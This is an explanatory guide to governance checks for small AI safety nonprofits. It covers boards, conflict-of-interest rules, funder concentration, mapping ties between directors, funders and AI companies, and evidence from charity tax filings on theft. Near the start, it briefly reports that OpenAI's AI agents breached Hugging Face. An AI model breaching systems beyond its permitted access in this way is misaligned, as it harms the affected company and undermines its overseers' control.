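# Governance checks that small AI safety nonprofits and labs could realistically adopt

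## What small AI safety groups are, and what governance checks can do for them

AI safety is the work of finding out how advanced artificial intelligence could do serious harm and making that harm less likely. Large AI companies, universities and governments employ some of the people who do this work. Small independent groups, with roughly 3 to 50 staff, do much of the rest. Among these groups, research nonprofits study how AI models behave and how people could keep control of them. Evaluators test companies' models for dangerous abilities and sometimes investigate after an accident. Advocacy groups campaign for regulation or for a halt to development. A few young companies sell testing or security tools and consider safety their purpose.

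Such groups can matter more than their size suggests. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that when OpenAI's AI agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI brought in two outside organisations to investigate, including the nonprofit Redwood Research. Anyone relying on such an investigation has reason to ask who would notice if the investigators went wrong.

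A big organisation can rely partly on its finance department, personnel office and lawyers for oversight. A group of eight people has none of these, but it can adopt governance checks, which are standing arrangements that let someone other than the leadership see, question or stop what the organisation does. Examples include a board member from outside the founders' circle, rules on conflicts of interest (private ties or interests that could sway, or reasonably seem to sway, a person's judgement in their role), an outside accountant's look at the books, a person to whom staff can speak in confidence, and a review of the group's plans by people who did not write them.

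### Boards, legal duties and grants

A board of directors holds final legal authority over an organisation. It appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and it approves or rejects the budget. English law calls a charity's directors trustees, and *Charity trustee*, the Charity Commission's guide for England and Wales, lists six duties for them. They must pursue the charity's purposes and no others, obey its governing document and the law, act in its best interests, manage its resources responsibly, use reasonable care and skill, and account for what the charity does. A majority can usually decide, but all trustees remain jointly responsible, so the whole board answers for the finances even if one member is treasurer. The trustees "and no one else" decide what best serves the charity's purposes, so a funder may decline to pay for a plan but has no right to decide for them.

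Two of those duties are directly relevant to a group that believes it is working to prevent a catastrophe. Trustees must advance the mission and obey the law, and nothing in the list lets them neglect one duty to fulfil the other. Trustees who spend money on the wrong purposes may have to repay it themselves, though the Commission describes personal liability as extremely rare.

American states usually group a director's obligations under a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. *A Guide to Minnesota's Charities Laws* says, for example, that a director who is warned of theft, mismanagement or misuse of assets has a duty to investigate, and may in some situations have to go to the police or the state's attorney general. California's attorney general has the primary responsibility for supervising charities there and can take those that misuse their assets to court, according to the office's *Attorney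 General Bonta Releases Updated Guide for Charities* (2024). But an attorney general has many thousands of charities to watch. A charity has no shareholders, and the people an AI safety group hopes to benefit, perhaps everyone alive, do not attend its meetings. Day to day, only the board has the legal power to stop a chief executive, and in a young group the chief executive often picked the board.

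Very small projects sometimes put off all this by working under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that gives them legal status, accounts and oversight, usually for a percentage of their income. The sponsor's board then serves as the project's legal board.

Most of these groups depend on grants from foundations, governments or rich individuals. A grant commonly lasts a year or a few years, and the grantmaker may restrict it to one project or let the group spend it freely. Because the grantmaker decides whether to renew the grant, it has a good deal of influence even without a board seat. A small number of donors supply much of the field's money. Stan reported that Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a large American grantmaker.

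### An example group

The example group is an invented nonprofit with eight staff, five directors and an income of $2 million a year. It lists four funders. A foundation gives 60% of the income, or $1.2 million. A regranting fund, which hands out money it received from larger donors, gives 20%, or $400,000. Two others give 10% each.

The regranting fund and the foundation get their money from the same donor, who therefore provides 80% of the group's income. Together, the foundation and the fund make up the group's main funder, meaning the donor, or set of grantmakers drawing on one donor, whose withdrawal would force the group to shrink or close. The group spends about $250,000 per staff member, all costs included. If only the foundation withdrew, the remaining $800,000 would keep three people, but if the donor behind both withdrew, the remaining $400,000 would keep one, or two with difficulty.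 A director who had read only the list of funders would plan for losing the foundation alone, and might also wrongly treat the fund's approval as independent of the foundation's.

### Four kinds of failure

Theft, in which someone takes the organisation's money or property for private use, is the simplest failure to describe. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, an early AI safety nonprofit now named the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reported $118,803 in theft in 2009, according to *SIAI* (2011), a prospective donor's reading of its tax returns. For comparison, the three large individual gifts listed there for 2007 totalled $323,000. *SIAI* also notes that the opening balance for 2006 differed by $70,179 from the balance implied by the previous year's figures, apparently because someone had left expenses out of one part of the form. No money was missing, but a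 board that read the return before filing it could have found the discrepancy before an outsider did.

Mistreatment of staff (bullying, harassment, retaliation and unfair dismissal) leaves little or no trace in the accounts. The person who knows about it is often junior, depends on the offender for a reference, and hopes to stay in a field with few employers. An ombudsperson can help by hearing concerns in confidence, explaining the options and reporting patterns. Ombudspersons are independent and impartial, and usually have no power to decide cases.

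Mission-justified misconduct is wrongdoing that those who commit it excuse by the good they expect it to do. The director of the example group might tell the foundation that a result is firmer than it is, because losing the grant would set back work that the director thinks is vital. An evaluator might soften a finding to keep its access to a company's models. Neither has to gain money personally, and colleagues may know and approve, since the people best placed to object share the same premise. The same reasoning can excuse much more serious acts than misleading a funder. Fortune (2026) reported that a cofounder of Stop AI, which campaigns against the building of superhuman AI, disappeared after he allegedly assaulted one of the group's leaders in a dispute in which he reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. Stop AI removed him. By the group's account, he had demanded access to its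 funds and a colleague had refused. If that is right, an ordinary control that kept any one person from reaching the money alone mattered a great deal.

A group can also make an honest strategic error. The example group might spend three years perfecting a test that measures the wrong thing, or publish research that helps companies build dangerous systems faster than it helps anyone contain them. This can happen even when everyone behaves well and the money goes where the funders intended. In that case the group needs a strategy review, in which outsiders examine its plans, assumptions and methods.

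The four need different checks because the evidence for them sits in different places.

| Failure | Where the evidence lies | Checks that fit | A check likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | Bank records, invoices, expense claims | Financial audit; two people to approve payments | Strategy review |
| Mistreatment of staff | What staff will say in private | Ombudsperson; an outside director whom staff can reach | Financial audit |
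| Mission-justified misconduct | Decisions, messages, and what leaders told funders or partners | Outside directors; conflict-of-interest rules; ombudsperson | Financial audit |
| Honest strategic error | Plans, assumptions, results | Strategy review | Ombudsperson |

The table uses "outside director" in a strict sense, to mean a voting board member with no job, grant, investment, family tie or close friendship that depends on the group, its leaders or its main funder. In a financial audit, an outside accountant examines whether the accounts are fairly stated. The auditor gives no opinion on strategy or ethics, so a clean audit is not proof of good conduct.

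Cases can move from one row to another. An overstated result in a grant report may begin as an honest mistake, then become misconduct if the director learns the truth and repeats it in the next report. It helps if staff can admit the mistake early without serious consequences, because a group that treats every wrong bet as an offence will teach them to keep quiet.

### Why conviction and friendship weaken restraint

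Even without a board to stop them, most people don't lie to funders, partly from habit and partly because a colleague might find out. Believing that the stakes are extreme weakens that habit, because a simple calculation can make a lie seem trivial. Suppose the director of the example group thinks its work lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With about eight billion people alive, that is 8,000 lives saved in expectation, before counting later generations, and a flattering lie in a grant report seems minor by comparison. But the calculation leaves out the damage if the lie is discovered, and it depends on an estimate made by the person who wants to send the report. Much of an outside director's value comes from having no stake in the answer. Such a person might cut the estimate by a factor of a thousand, or ask why the group can't simply tell the foundation the truth.

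Researchers who study nongovernmental organisations (NGOs) use the term "NGO halo effect" for the way an organisation's belief in its own goodness can lead to bad conduct. *How Moral Goodness Drives Unethical Behavior* (2023) analysed 34 interviews with NGO staff and volunteers and identified 151 cases of unethical behaviour, of 17 types. It attributed 45% of the cases to moral naivety, in which people assume that good colleagues do no wrong, so nobody watches them. It attributed another 25% to moral superiority, in which people put the organisation's values above outside laws and norms, and 22% to moral justification, in which a good end excuses the means. These shares reflect how the researchers classified the interviewees' accounts, and they don't measure how much misconduct idealism adds.

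A later survey study supports this. *How the 'NGO Halo' Increases Risk of Unethical Practices* (De Bruin Cardoso, Meyer and Kaptein, 2025) describes a questionnaire for measuring the halo and reports that idealising an NGO's mission, morals and people was associated with more unethical behaviour. The causation could partly run the other way, since people who have behaved unethically have a motive to think highly of the cause they did it for.

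The naivety figure is probably the most useful of these numbers for someone designing checks. It is twice the share for justification, and the remedy is easier because a group can require a second signature on payments without first settling an argument about ends and means. Nonprofit Quarterly reviewed a Washington Post database of nonprofit losses and similarly observed that, in many cases, the thieves were people whose colleagues would have found the act inconceivable.

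Friendships can make it harder to speak up in AI safety, where the same people often work together and know each other socially. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) looked at the twelve member organisations of one evaluators' association and found names recurring on boards and elsewhere. A researcher at the example group might doubt the director's report to the foundation, but the director is a friend of two board members, and perhaps of the grant officer who will read the researcher's own application next year. Even if nobody threatens her, she can see that speaking up might hurt her career, and may decide that the numbers were only a little off. A board member in the same circle has a different problem, because he has already heard the director's side of the story socially and found it convincing.

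### What tax filings show about theft

There is little evidence on whether governance checks work in small organisations, and much of it concerns theft. One large study used a change in American tax rules. Since 2008, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has required charities to state on their annual return, Form 990, whether they became aware of a significant asset diversion during the year. A diversion is any unauthorised use of the charity's assets, including embezzlement and theft. It is significant if it exceeds any of three thresholds: 5% of the year's gross receipts, 5% of total assets, or $250,000. For the example group, a loss of just over $100,000 would exceed the first threshold.

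Harris, Petrovits and Yetman (2015), in *Why Bad Things Happen to Good Organizations*, began with 1,177 diversions reported from 2008 to 2012. They dropped organisations that were not public charities, returns with missing data, one duplicate, and 53 cases in which the charity had reported a diversion by mistake, often after selling or transferring property. That left 764 charity-years (one charity's return for one year) from 682 charities. Of these, 52% had budgets under $1 million, and another 29% had budgets between $1 million and $4.9 million, the range that includes the example group. Half of the 764 returns identified the culprit as someone inside the organisation, 12% identified an outsider, and the rest did not specify which. Only 319 gave the amount lost, which averaged $1.5 million.

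The researchers then paired each of these returns with one from a charity that had reported no diversion, in the same year and line of work and as close as possible in total spending. They compared the two groups on eleven governance measures, first one at a time and then together in a logistic regression, which estimates how each measure relates to the odds of a diversion while holding the others fixed. The regression also adjusted for each charity's age, growth, size, number of revenue sources and share of spending that went on programmes. Eight of the eleven measures describe things a small group could decide for itself.

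| Measure | Charities reporting a diversion | Matched charities | Coefficient with all measures included (p-value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial audit | 52% | 67% | −0.350 (0.001) |
| Management kept in-house | 86% | 92% | −0.342 (0.001) |
| Written conflict-of-interest policy | 66% | 76% | −0.193 (0.019) |
| Board receives the tax return before filing | 73% | 80% | −0.191 (0.010) |
| No family or business ties among key people | 77% | 81% | −0.103 (0.110) |
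| Average share of directors who are independent | 81% | 84% | −0.054 (0.308) |
| Audit committee | 51% | 64% | −0.034 (0.369) |
| Whistleblower policy | 45% | 53% | 0.015 (0.430) |

A negative coefficient means fewer diversions, and a small p-value means that chance alone would seldom produce so strong a link. Harris and colleagues report that an audit and in-house management were each associated with about a 35% lower likelihood of diversion. They seem to have taken that percentage directly from the coefficients, but a coefficient of −0.35 in a logistic model means odds about 30% lower, so the link is slightly weaker than they report. Converted the same way, the coefficients for a conflict-of-interest policy and board review of the return each mean odds about 17% lower. The p-values are one-tailed because the researchers tested only for an effect in the direction they expected. Two-tailed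 p-values would be twice as large, but all four measures would still be significant at the usual 5% level. The link with audits was weaker during the financial crisis, in 2008 and 2009, and lost statistical significance.

The remaining three measures concern outside money. Government grants and municipal bond debt each had a coefficient of about −0.38, and restricted donations had one of −0.14. Few AI safety groups will issue a bond, but the pattern fits the idea that funders who set conditions also check the accounts.

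Many small groups outsource some work, but their management can still count as in-house. The IRS counts management as outsourced when an outside party hires and fires staff or plans the budget, but not when it only processes payroll. Paying a bookkeeper therefore does not put a group in the riskier category, though letting a contractor run its finances unsupervised may.

Having a whistleblower policy was, on its own, associated with fewer diversions (−0.245, p below 0.001). The association disappeared once the model included the other measures, and it was also absent from all three alternative models that the researchers tabulated. Charities with a whistleblower policy tend to have other safeguards too, and those seem to account for the difference. This is weak evidence against having ways to report wrongdoing. Charities report on the form only whether they have a policy, not whether anyone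 responds to reports. A working channel also brings thefts to light, which adds to the count of reported diversions. Harris and colleagues cite an earlier study of 128 frauds, by Holtfreter (2008), in which organisations with an anonymous hotline lost less money.

The researchers found an association and do not claim a cause. Careful leaders may both commission audits and restrict access to the chequebook, and the data cannot separate the two effects. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat gives better evidence of cause and effect, but it studied factories. The figures are also self-reported. A charity is counted as a victim only if a theft happened and someone noticed and reported it, and a charity can claim a policy that nobody follows. Harris and colleagues argue that both problems bias the data against their findings, since better-run charities should detect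 and report more. That is reasonable for audits, but less reassuring about the matched charities, some of which may not have noticed their losses.

The larger gap, for AI safety groups, is that the study concerns theft. It starts from the "fraud triangle", a 1950s theory by the criminologist Donald Cressey that a thief needs a pressing motive, an opportunity, and a way to justify the act to himself. The eleven measures deal mainly with opportunity. In mission-justified misconduct, the cause provides the justification, and the director's ordinary job may provide the opportunity. Suppose the example group won its $1.2 million with an overstated result and then spent every dollar on salaries that the board had approved. It could answer "no" to the question about asset diversions, and its auditor could find the accounts in order.

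A higher share of independent directors was associated with fewer diversions when considered alone (−0.217, p = 0.017). The association shrank to −0.123 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.118) once the analysis also accounted for conflict-of-interest policies and the absence of family and business ties. This is weak evidence against recruiting outside directors. At least half of the charities in each group reported that all their directors were independent, which left little variation to analyze, and the definition of independence was loose. The IRS counts directors as independent if the charity did not pay them as officers or employees, paid them no more than $10,000 as contractors, and had no reportable transactions with them or their families. The example group could therefore truthfully report a fully independent board even if all five directors were the chief executive's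 housemates or members of the main funder's staff.

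## Mapping the ties between directors, funders, staff and AI companies

A group that wants a stricter test of independence than the IRS's has to ask about friendships, housing and funders itself, and write down the answers. It should do this before recruiting directors or writing rules, because it can't judge whether a director is independent of the main funder without knowing who that funder is and whom the director knows there.

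### Drawing the map

The map can be a spreadsheet that starts with a list of the group's directors, executives, funders, key contractors such as the bookkeeper and the lawyer, and the AI companies it studies. The list should also name the people who handle each grant. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a typical grant there now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the main investigator, so a friendship with either of them may matter more than a tie to anyone else at the funder.

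Each person on the list then answers the same questions about everyone else on it:

- Do you work for them, or did you in the past?
- Has either of you given the other a grant, or helped to decide on one?
- Do you own shares or options in any of the companies?
- Are you married to, dating or a former partner of anyone listed?
- Do you share a home with any of them, or did you?
- Who among them is a close friend?

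People will interpret the question about friendship differently. A workable test is whether you would find it painful to vote for the person's dismissal. If the example group lists 16 names, there are 120 possible pairs, but most will be blank. Part of its map might look like this, with two people keeping the private entries:

| Between | Tie | Dates | Source | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
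| Regranting fund and foundation | Same donor behind both | Since 2023 | The fund's website | Everyone |
| Director A and the foundation | Employee | Since 2024 | The foundation's staff page | Everyone |
| Director B and the chief executive | Former housemates, still close friends | Shared a house 2020–2023 | Both of them | The two keepers |
| Director C and an AI company the group tests | Shares from a former job | Left the job in 2024 | Director C | The board |
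| Head of research and a grant officer at the regranting fund | Dating | Since spring 2026 | Head of research | The two keepers |

Funders and AI companies won't fill in a form, so the group has to use public records for them. An American charity's public tax return usually leaves out its donors' names, but a private foundation's return lists its grants, so searching from the funder's side is often easier. Trace, a database run by the grantmaking platform Manifund, covers more than 4,900 AI safety grants. But public records have gaps. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) notes that Coefficient's grants database omitted a $160 million grant to Resolution, a new research organisation, and more than $70 million for Redwood Research. Asking the funder whose money it is giving is often quicker than searching.

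That question matters most when money passes through a regrantor, because the map should record the original donor as well as the organisation that sent the payment. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), an announcement by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, names five principal supporters: Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, and the AI Safety Fund. These supporters have financial ties to one another. SFF's money in 2025 came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences also paid into the AI Safety Fund, as did Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Coefficient Giving has funded CSET. To draw its own map, FAR.AI would need to know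 how much of each donor's money arrived by each route, and how much came from companies whose models it might study.

### Counting funders and independent judgements

A long list of funders can hide dependence on one of them. The effective number of funders corrects for this. To calculate it, square each funder's share of the group's income, add up the squares, and divide 1 by the total:

effective number of funders = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ²)

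The example group's four funders provide 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% of its income. The squares of these shares are 0.36, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01, which add up to 0.42, so the effective number is 2.4. This means the group's income is about as concentrated as if it had 2.4 funders of equal size. Merging the foundation and the regranting fund, which share a donor, gives shares of 80%, 10% and 10%. The squares then add up to 0.66, and the effective number falls to 1.5.

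The measure can make a group's funding look more secure than it is. A group that gets half its income from one donor and 1% from each of fifty others has an effective number of 3.9, but would lose half its income if the large donor left. The largest donor's share should therefore appear next to the effective number.

A similar calculation applies to directors. Suppose each of *n* directors estimates something, such as the chance that a project will succeed, and their errors all have the same variance, σ². If the errors are independent, the average of the estimates has variance σ²/n. If every pair of errors has correlation *r*, the variance of the average is larger, at σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Asking how many fully independent directors would produce that same variance gives:

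effective number of independent judgements = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With five directors and *r* = 0.5, the formula gives 5/3, or about 1.7. The 0.5 is illustrative, not measured, so no board should report 1.7 as a fact about itself. The formula also assumes that the board averages its members' estimates, while real boards argue, defer to each other and vote.

It is still useful for comparing ways to improve a board. Adding five more directors of the same kind raises the effective number only from 1.7 to 1.8, and at *r* = 0.5 no number of such directors can raise it above 2. On these assumptions, replacing one of the original five with someone whose errors are unrelated to the others' helps more, raising the effective number to about 2.3.

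Correlation here means that directors tend to make the same errors, perhaps because they read the same forecasts, trained under the same people, or heard the chief executive's version of events at the same dinner. Agreement alone doesn't show this, since directors may agree because they are all correct.

### Where the field's money comes from

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The couple have given away more than $4 billion, according to Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025). Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it directed over $1 billion across all causes in 2025, including over $200 million from other donors.

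Manifund's bulletin, last updated on November 1, 2026, estimates how much each of thirteen funders, including Manifund itself, gives to AI safety. The percentages below are shares of their combined total.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M (72%) | $1B (54%) | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M (13%) | Owns a large stake in OpenAI |
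| Longview Philanthropy | $60M (11%) | $200M (11%) | Mostly donors it advises |
| SFF | $35M (6%) | $64M (3%) | Tallinn; Moskovitz joined in 2026 |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M (2%) | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others |
| Eight others | $62M (11%) | $293M (16%) | Various |

The shares are rough because the table leaves out governments, AI companies' spending on their own safety research, and some smaller donors, and it counts some money twice where one funder gives to another. Coefficient Giving puts its 2025 commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding at $351 million, which would make its share 69%. The 2026 column is less reliable because it mixes grants made with plans. For example, Longview has taken down the page with its $200 million target, and by November the OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its grants in this area.

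If each of the thirteen counts as a separate funder, the field's effective number of funders was about 1.8 in 2025 and would be about 3.0 in 2026. The second figure is too high because some of those funders share donors. In SFF's main 2026 round, Tallinn is paying $34.1 million and Moskovitz $29.0 million. A nonprofit with one grant from Coefficient and another from SFF could fairly say in 2025 that it had two separate donors. If it received the same grants in 2026, Moskovitz might have funded both.

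Tallinn's own share is much smaller. SFF's $35 million was about 6% of the 2025 total. His part of SFF's 2026 round and the $10 million he conditionally offered to Lightcone Commons, a new grantmaking service, would together be about 2% of the 2026 total.

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) acknowledges that Coefficient and Good Ventures account for "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropy. It also says that many of Coefficient's top grantees want to get only a minority of their income from any single source. The balance of funding could soon change, since Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away most of their fortunes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*).

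### Ties between funders, evaluators and AI companies

One person can account for several ties on the map. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy with Moskovitz and Tuna, and he sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. He is married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, and joined the company in January 2025 to work on its policy for managing the risks of powerful models. *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) also reports that Karnofsky was once roommates with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and Daniela's brother, and that Karnofsky and Daniela later lived with Dario while they were engaged. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists Daniela Amodei as chair of the company's board.

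These facts connect the field's largest funder with two of the companies that its grantees study. They don't show that Karnofsky influences grants at Coefficient, which Alexander Berger now runs. But an evaluator that tests Anthropic's models with Coefficient's money should already have a written record of the connection in case a journalist asks.

Moskovitz has a more direct financial tie. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) excerpts a New York Times article reporting that he was one of Anthropic's earliest investors and served as a nonvoting observer on its board. His stake was expected to be worth billions when the company went public. If a nonprofit with a Coefficient grant publishes a damaging finding about Anthropic, it could therefore cost its own main donor money. The effect of this tie is hard to judge, since Moskovitz has also said publicly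 that he worries Anthropic and AI are advancing too fast for society to control.

Coefficient has tried to limit this kind of conflict. According to Manifund, it announced in October 2026 that it and Good Ventures would by default keep no stake in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in and donate the equity to the Against Malaria Foundation. A map still needs a separate entry for anything the donors own personally.

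The map should also show who votes the shares. Two charities that own Anthropic stock have given Dario Amodei their votes through irrevocable proxies, as Rijo (2026) found in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. These charities can't vote against the company's management, but they still gain when the share price rises.

Other funders also have links to the industry. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large part of OpenAI, and Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the foundation's AI resilience programme. A group that accepted a grant from the foundation while testing OpenAI's models would have a financial tie to the company even if the company paid it nothing. Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, co-founded a foundation that has funded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Apollo's map should list any AI companies in which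 his investment firm owns shares.

Some reported ties need checking before they go on a map as facts. The newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs* says that Tallinn led Anthropic's first major funding round in 2021 and is the main funder of SaferAI, a nonprofit that scores AI companies, including Anthropic, on how they manage risk. The same article puts Coefficient's giving across all causes since 2011 at about $336 million, but Coefficient directed three times that in 2025 alone. Because the article makes such a large error, the entry for SaferAI should read "reported, unconfirmed" until SaferAI or Tallinn confirms it.

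People also move between funders, grantees and companies. Berger disclosed in his 2025 letter that his wife had joined MATS, a research training programme that Coefficient funds. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) described moving from the funder to the company within about two weeks. JueYan Zhang, who runs one AI safety fund, advises Schmidt Sciences on its AI safety programme, so an applicant he turns down at one may meet him again at the other. FAR.AI has received SFF money and belongs to a panel that gives SFF nonbinding opinions on proposed grants to other groups.

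### What can be said for overlap

A small technical field will have ties like these even if everyone behaves well. MATS runs several cohorts of about 100 people a year and reports that over 80% of its alumni now work full-time in AI safety and security. A researcher, her grant officer and her contact at an AI company may well have taken the same course. The people best able to judge whether a test for dangerous abilities works have often built the kind of model being tested, or worked with people who did. A board that excluded all of them might be independent but unable to understand the research.

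A tie gives someone a reason to be partial, but showing that they were partial takes other evidence. For SaferAI, that evidence would be its scores. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that SaferAI has lowered Anthropic's score three times. If true, this counts against the idea that Tallinn's money bought a favourable rating, but it doesn't settle the matter, because Anthropic still ranked first and nobody knows what scores a rater with no such tie would have given.

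There is more disagreement about people who hold several posts at once, such as a funder's employee who sits on a grantee's board. The employee owes loyalty to two organisations that will sometimes want different things, for instance when the grantee considers accepting a rival funder's conditions, and even an honest person can't put both first. Someone with five such roles has ten pairs that could conflict. Supporters of the arrangement argue that the grantee already depends on the funder, so a shared employee brings in no new outside interest and leaves fewer people to vet. They add that the funder gets an early view of how the grantee uses its money. These advantages may be real, but they don't remove the conflict of loyalty.

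The map can do harm if people treat it as a list of suspects. Staff who expect to lose a project if they disclose a romance will leave it out, and the group will be worse informed than before. It helps to say at the start that most entries will lead to no action, and that the usual response to a serious one is recusal (stepping out of the discussion and the vote) on the matters it affects.

### Keeping the map current and its private entries private

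Maps of this field go out of date quickly. One drawn in January 2026 could have been wrong in three places by the autumn. That year, SFF gained a second major donor, the Long-Term Future Fund closed and sent most of its remaining money through Lightcone Commons, and Coefficient handed one of its grant programmes to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that it also funds.

The example group could redo the whole map once a year, before the board approves the budget, and update it whenever it gains a director, an executive, a funder, a major contractor or a new company to study. People should report changes in their own ties within a month, or immediately if the tie could affect an upcoming decision. When a tie ends, the entry should stay for a few years with its end date, since former colleagues and partners can still sway a judgement. Some ties will remain unknown whatever the group does.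 For example, two of the twelve people who recommended SFF's 2026 grants were anonymous.

Jobs, board seats and grants can go in a part of the map that all staff and funders may read, and a group that evaluates AI companies has good reason to publish that part. Relationships, housing and friendships belong in a separate file that only two people can open, ideally including an outside director. Neither should be the chief executive, who could use knowledge of whom an employee is dating against that employee in a dispute. Each keeper should also hold the other's entries, so that neither is the only judge of their own ties.

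The private file should contain as little as possible. No one should have to disclose more than "close personal tie, since spring 2026", provided the group then treats the tie as a close one. European data protection law specially protects information about a person's sex life or sexual orientation, which a partner's name can reveal, so a group in Europe should take legal advice before recording names.

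The board rarely needs to know what the tie is. Suppose the example group's head of research is dating the grant officer at the regranting fund. A keeper can tell the chair that someone else should write the renewal application, and tell the head of research to ask the grant officer to inform the fund. The other directors only need to know that the head of research has a personal tie to someone at the fund.

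## Recruiting directors who are independent in practice

A group can use the map of ties to judge whether a director is independent, but it still has to choose a test. The strict test for an outside director rules out pay, close friendships and ties to the main funder, and its result can differ from that of the legal test.

### Legal tests and a stricter one

American charities report on Form 990 how many of their directors are independent, and according to the IRS's *Form 990 Part VI* they must use the IRS's definition. Its limits on pay and transactions apply for the whole year and cover related organisations as well as the charity itself. A director can still count as independent if he donates to the charity, however much he gives, or receives reasonable pay for serving on the board.

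California's *Corporations Code section 5227* allows at most 49% of a public-benefit nonprofit's directors to be "interested persons", so a board of five may have two. These are people whom the nonprofit has paid for services in the past 12 months, along with their spouses, siblings, ancestors, descendants and in-laws. Friends, unmarried partners and funders' employees don't count towards the limit. A court can order a board that breaks the limit to add or remove directors.

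British guidance, in the Charity Commission's *Conflicts of interest*, also covers conflicts of loyalty, in which a trustee's loyalty to an employer, a friend or the body that appointed them could affect a decision, or appear to. Boards should ask candidates about such ties and think hard before appointing anyone likely to have serious or frequent conflicts. But the guidance sets no minimum number of trustees who must be free of such conflicts.

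The example group shows how much the results can differ. Directors A, B and C are the three on its map. Director D is the chief executive, and Director E is a retired hospital finance director who knew nobody at the group before joining.

| Director | IRS test | California limit | UK guidance | Outside director on the strict test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, employee of the foundation | Independent, unless the foundation pays her for her work on this board | Not interested | Conflict of loyalty | No |
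| B, the chief executive's former housemate and close friend | Independent | Not interested | Conflict of loyalty | No |
| C, owns shares in an AI company the group tests | Independent | Not interested | Conflict over that company | Doubtful |
| D, chief executive | Not independent | Interested | Needs legal authority for the salary | No |
| E, retired finance director | Independent | Not interested | Nothing to declare | Yes |

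The group can report four independent directors out of five, and it has one interested director where California would allow two. On the strict test it has one outside director, or two if C counts. C is doubtful because a damaging report by the group could lower the value of her shares. She could sell them or step out whenever the company comes up, but stepping out won't work if the group spends most of its time on that company.

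Director B is the clearest case of someone who passes the legal tests but fails the strict one. He counts as just as independent as E on Form 990, but he lived with the chief executive for three years. If a researcher told the board that the chief executive had overstated a result to the foundation, B would find it painful to vote for a dismissal.

A stricter test needs little extra paperwork. The IRS lets a charity rely on an annual questionnaire signed by each director, and the charity can add questions about friends, housing and funders.

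### Why one outside director is too few

An outside director will sometimes be ill, travelling or conflicted. If that happens for one decision in five, a board with only one outside director will make 20% of its decisions without any outsider. With two outside directors whose absences are unrelated, the figure falls to 4%. A lone outsider also has no other outsider to consult, so when something seems wrong to her and the other four directors look untroubled, she can't easily tell whether she has noticed a problem or just doesn't know the field.

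Two outside directors are a sensible minimum, but on a board of five the other three can outvote them. Three outside directors are a majority and can dismiss the chief executive. Having three also helps when other directors have to step out. In the case of the overstated result, A should step out because she works for the foundation, B because of the friendship, and D because the complaint is about him. That leaves only C and E, so the board can't act if the bylaws require three directors for a decision and don't count those who have stepped out. If another outside director held B's seat, three would remain and the board could act.

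The Good Governance Steering Group's *Charity Governance Code* (2025), a voluntary British code, suggests 5 to 12 trustees, which very small groups may not manage. Karnofsky, in *Nonprofit Boards are Weird*, thinks a year-old nonprofit with three employees shouldn't put much energy into building a great board, and can reasonably start with two or three people the founder trusts to fire him if necessary. He suggests that founders ask what could go wrong if the board paid no attention. If the worst outcome is a modest budget badly spent, a simple board will do. The worst outcome would be more serious for a three-person evaluator with access to a company's unreleased models.

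### Effective Ventures before and after FTX

Effective Ventures was a pair of linked charities, one British and one American, that acted as fiscal sponsor for many projects in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many people in AI safety belong to it. One of the movement's largest funders was FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022 amid allegations of fraud.

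Two of the British charity's trustees also had roles at the funder. Nick Beckstead was chief executive of the FTX Foundation, and Will MacAskill was an unpaid adviser to its Future Fund. According to the Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024), the charity was holding £3.3 million and $300,000 from FTX and its affiliates. The other trustees set that money aside and excluded Beckstead and MacAskill from decisions about the bankruptcy.

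According to a commenter on *Bad Omens in current EA Governance*, a critique of the charities' structure, the British board had five members, so the recusals left three to handle the crisis. One of them resigned after the charity reported a past safeguarding incident involving that trustee. This appears to have left only Tasha McCauley and Claire Zabel until Lincoln Quirk joined in May 2023. Zabel was a senior programme officer at Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, which also funded projects inside the charity.

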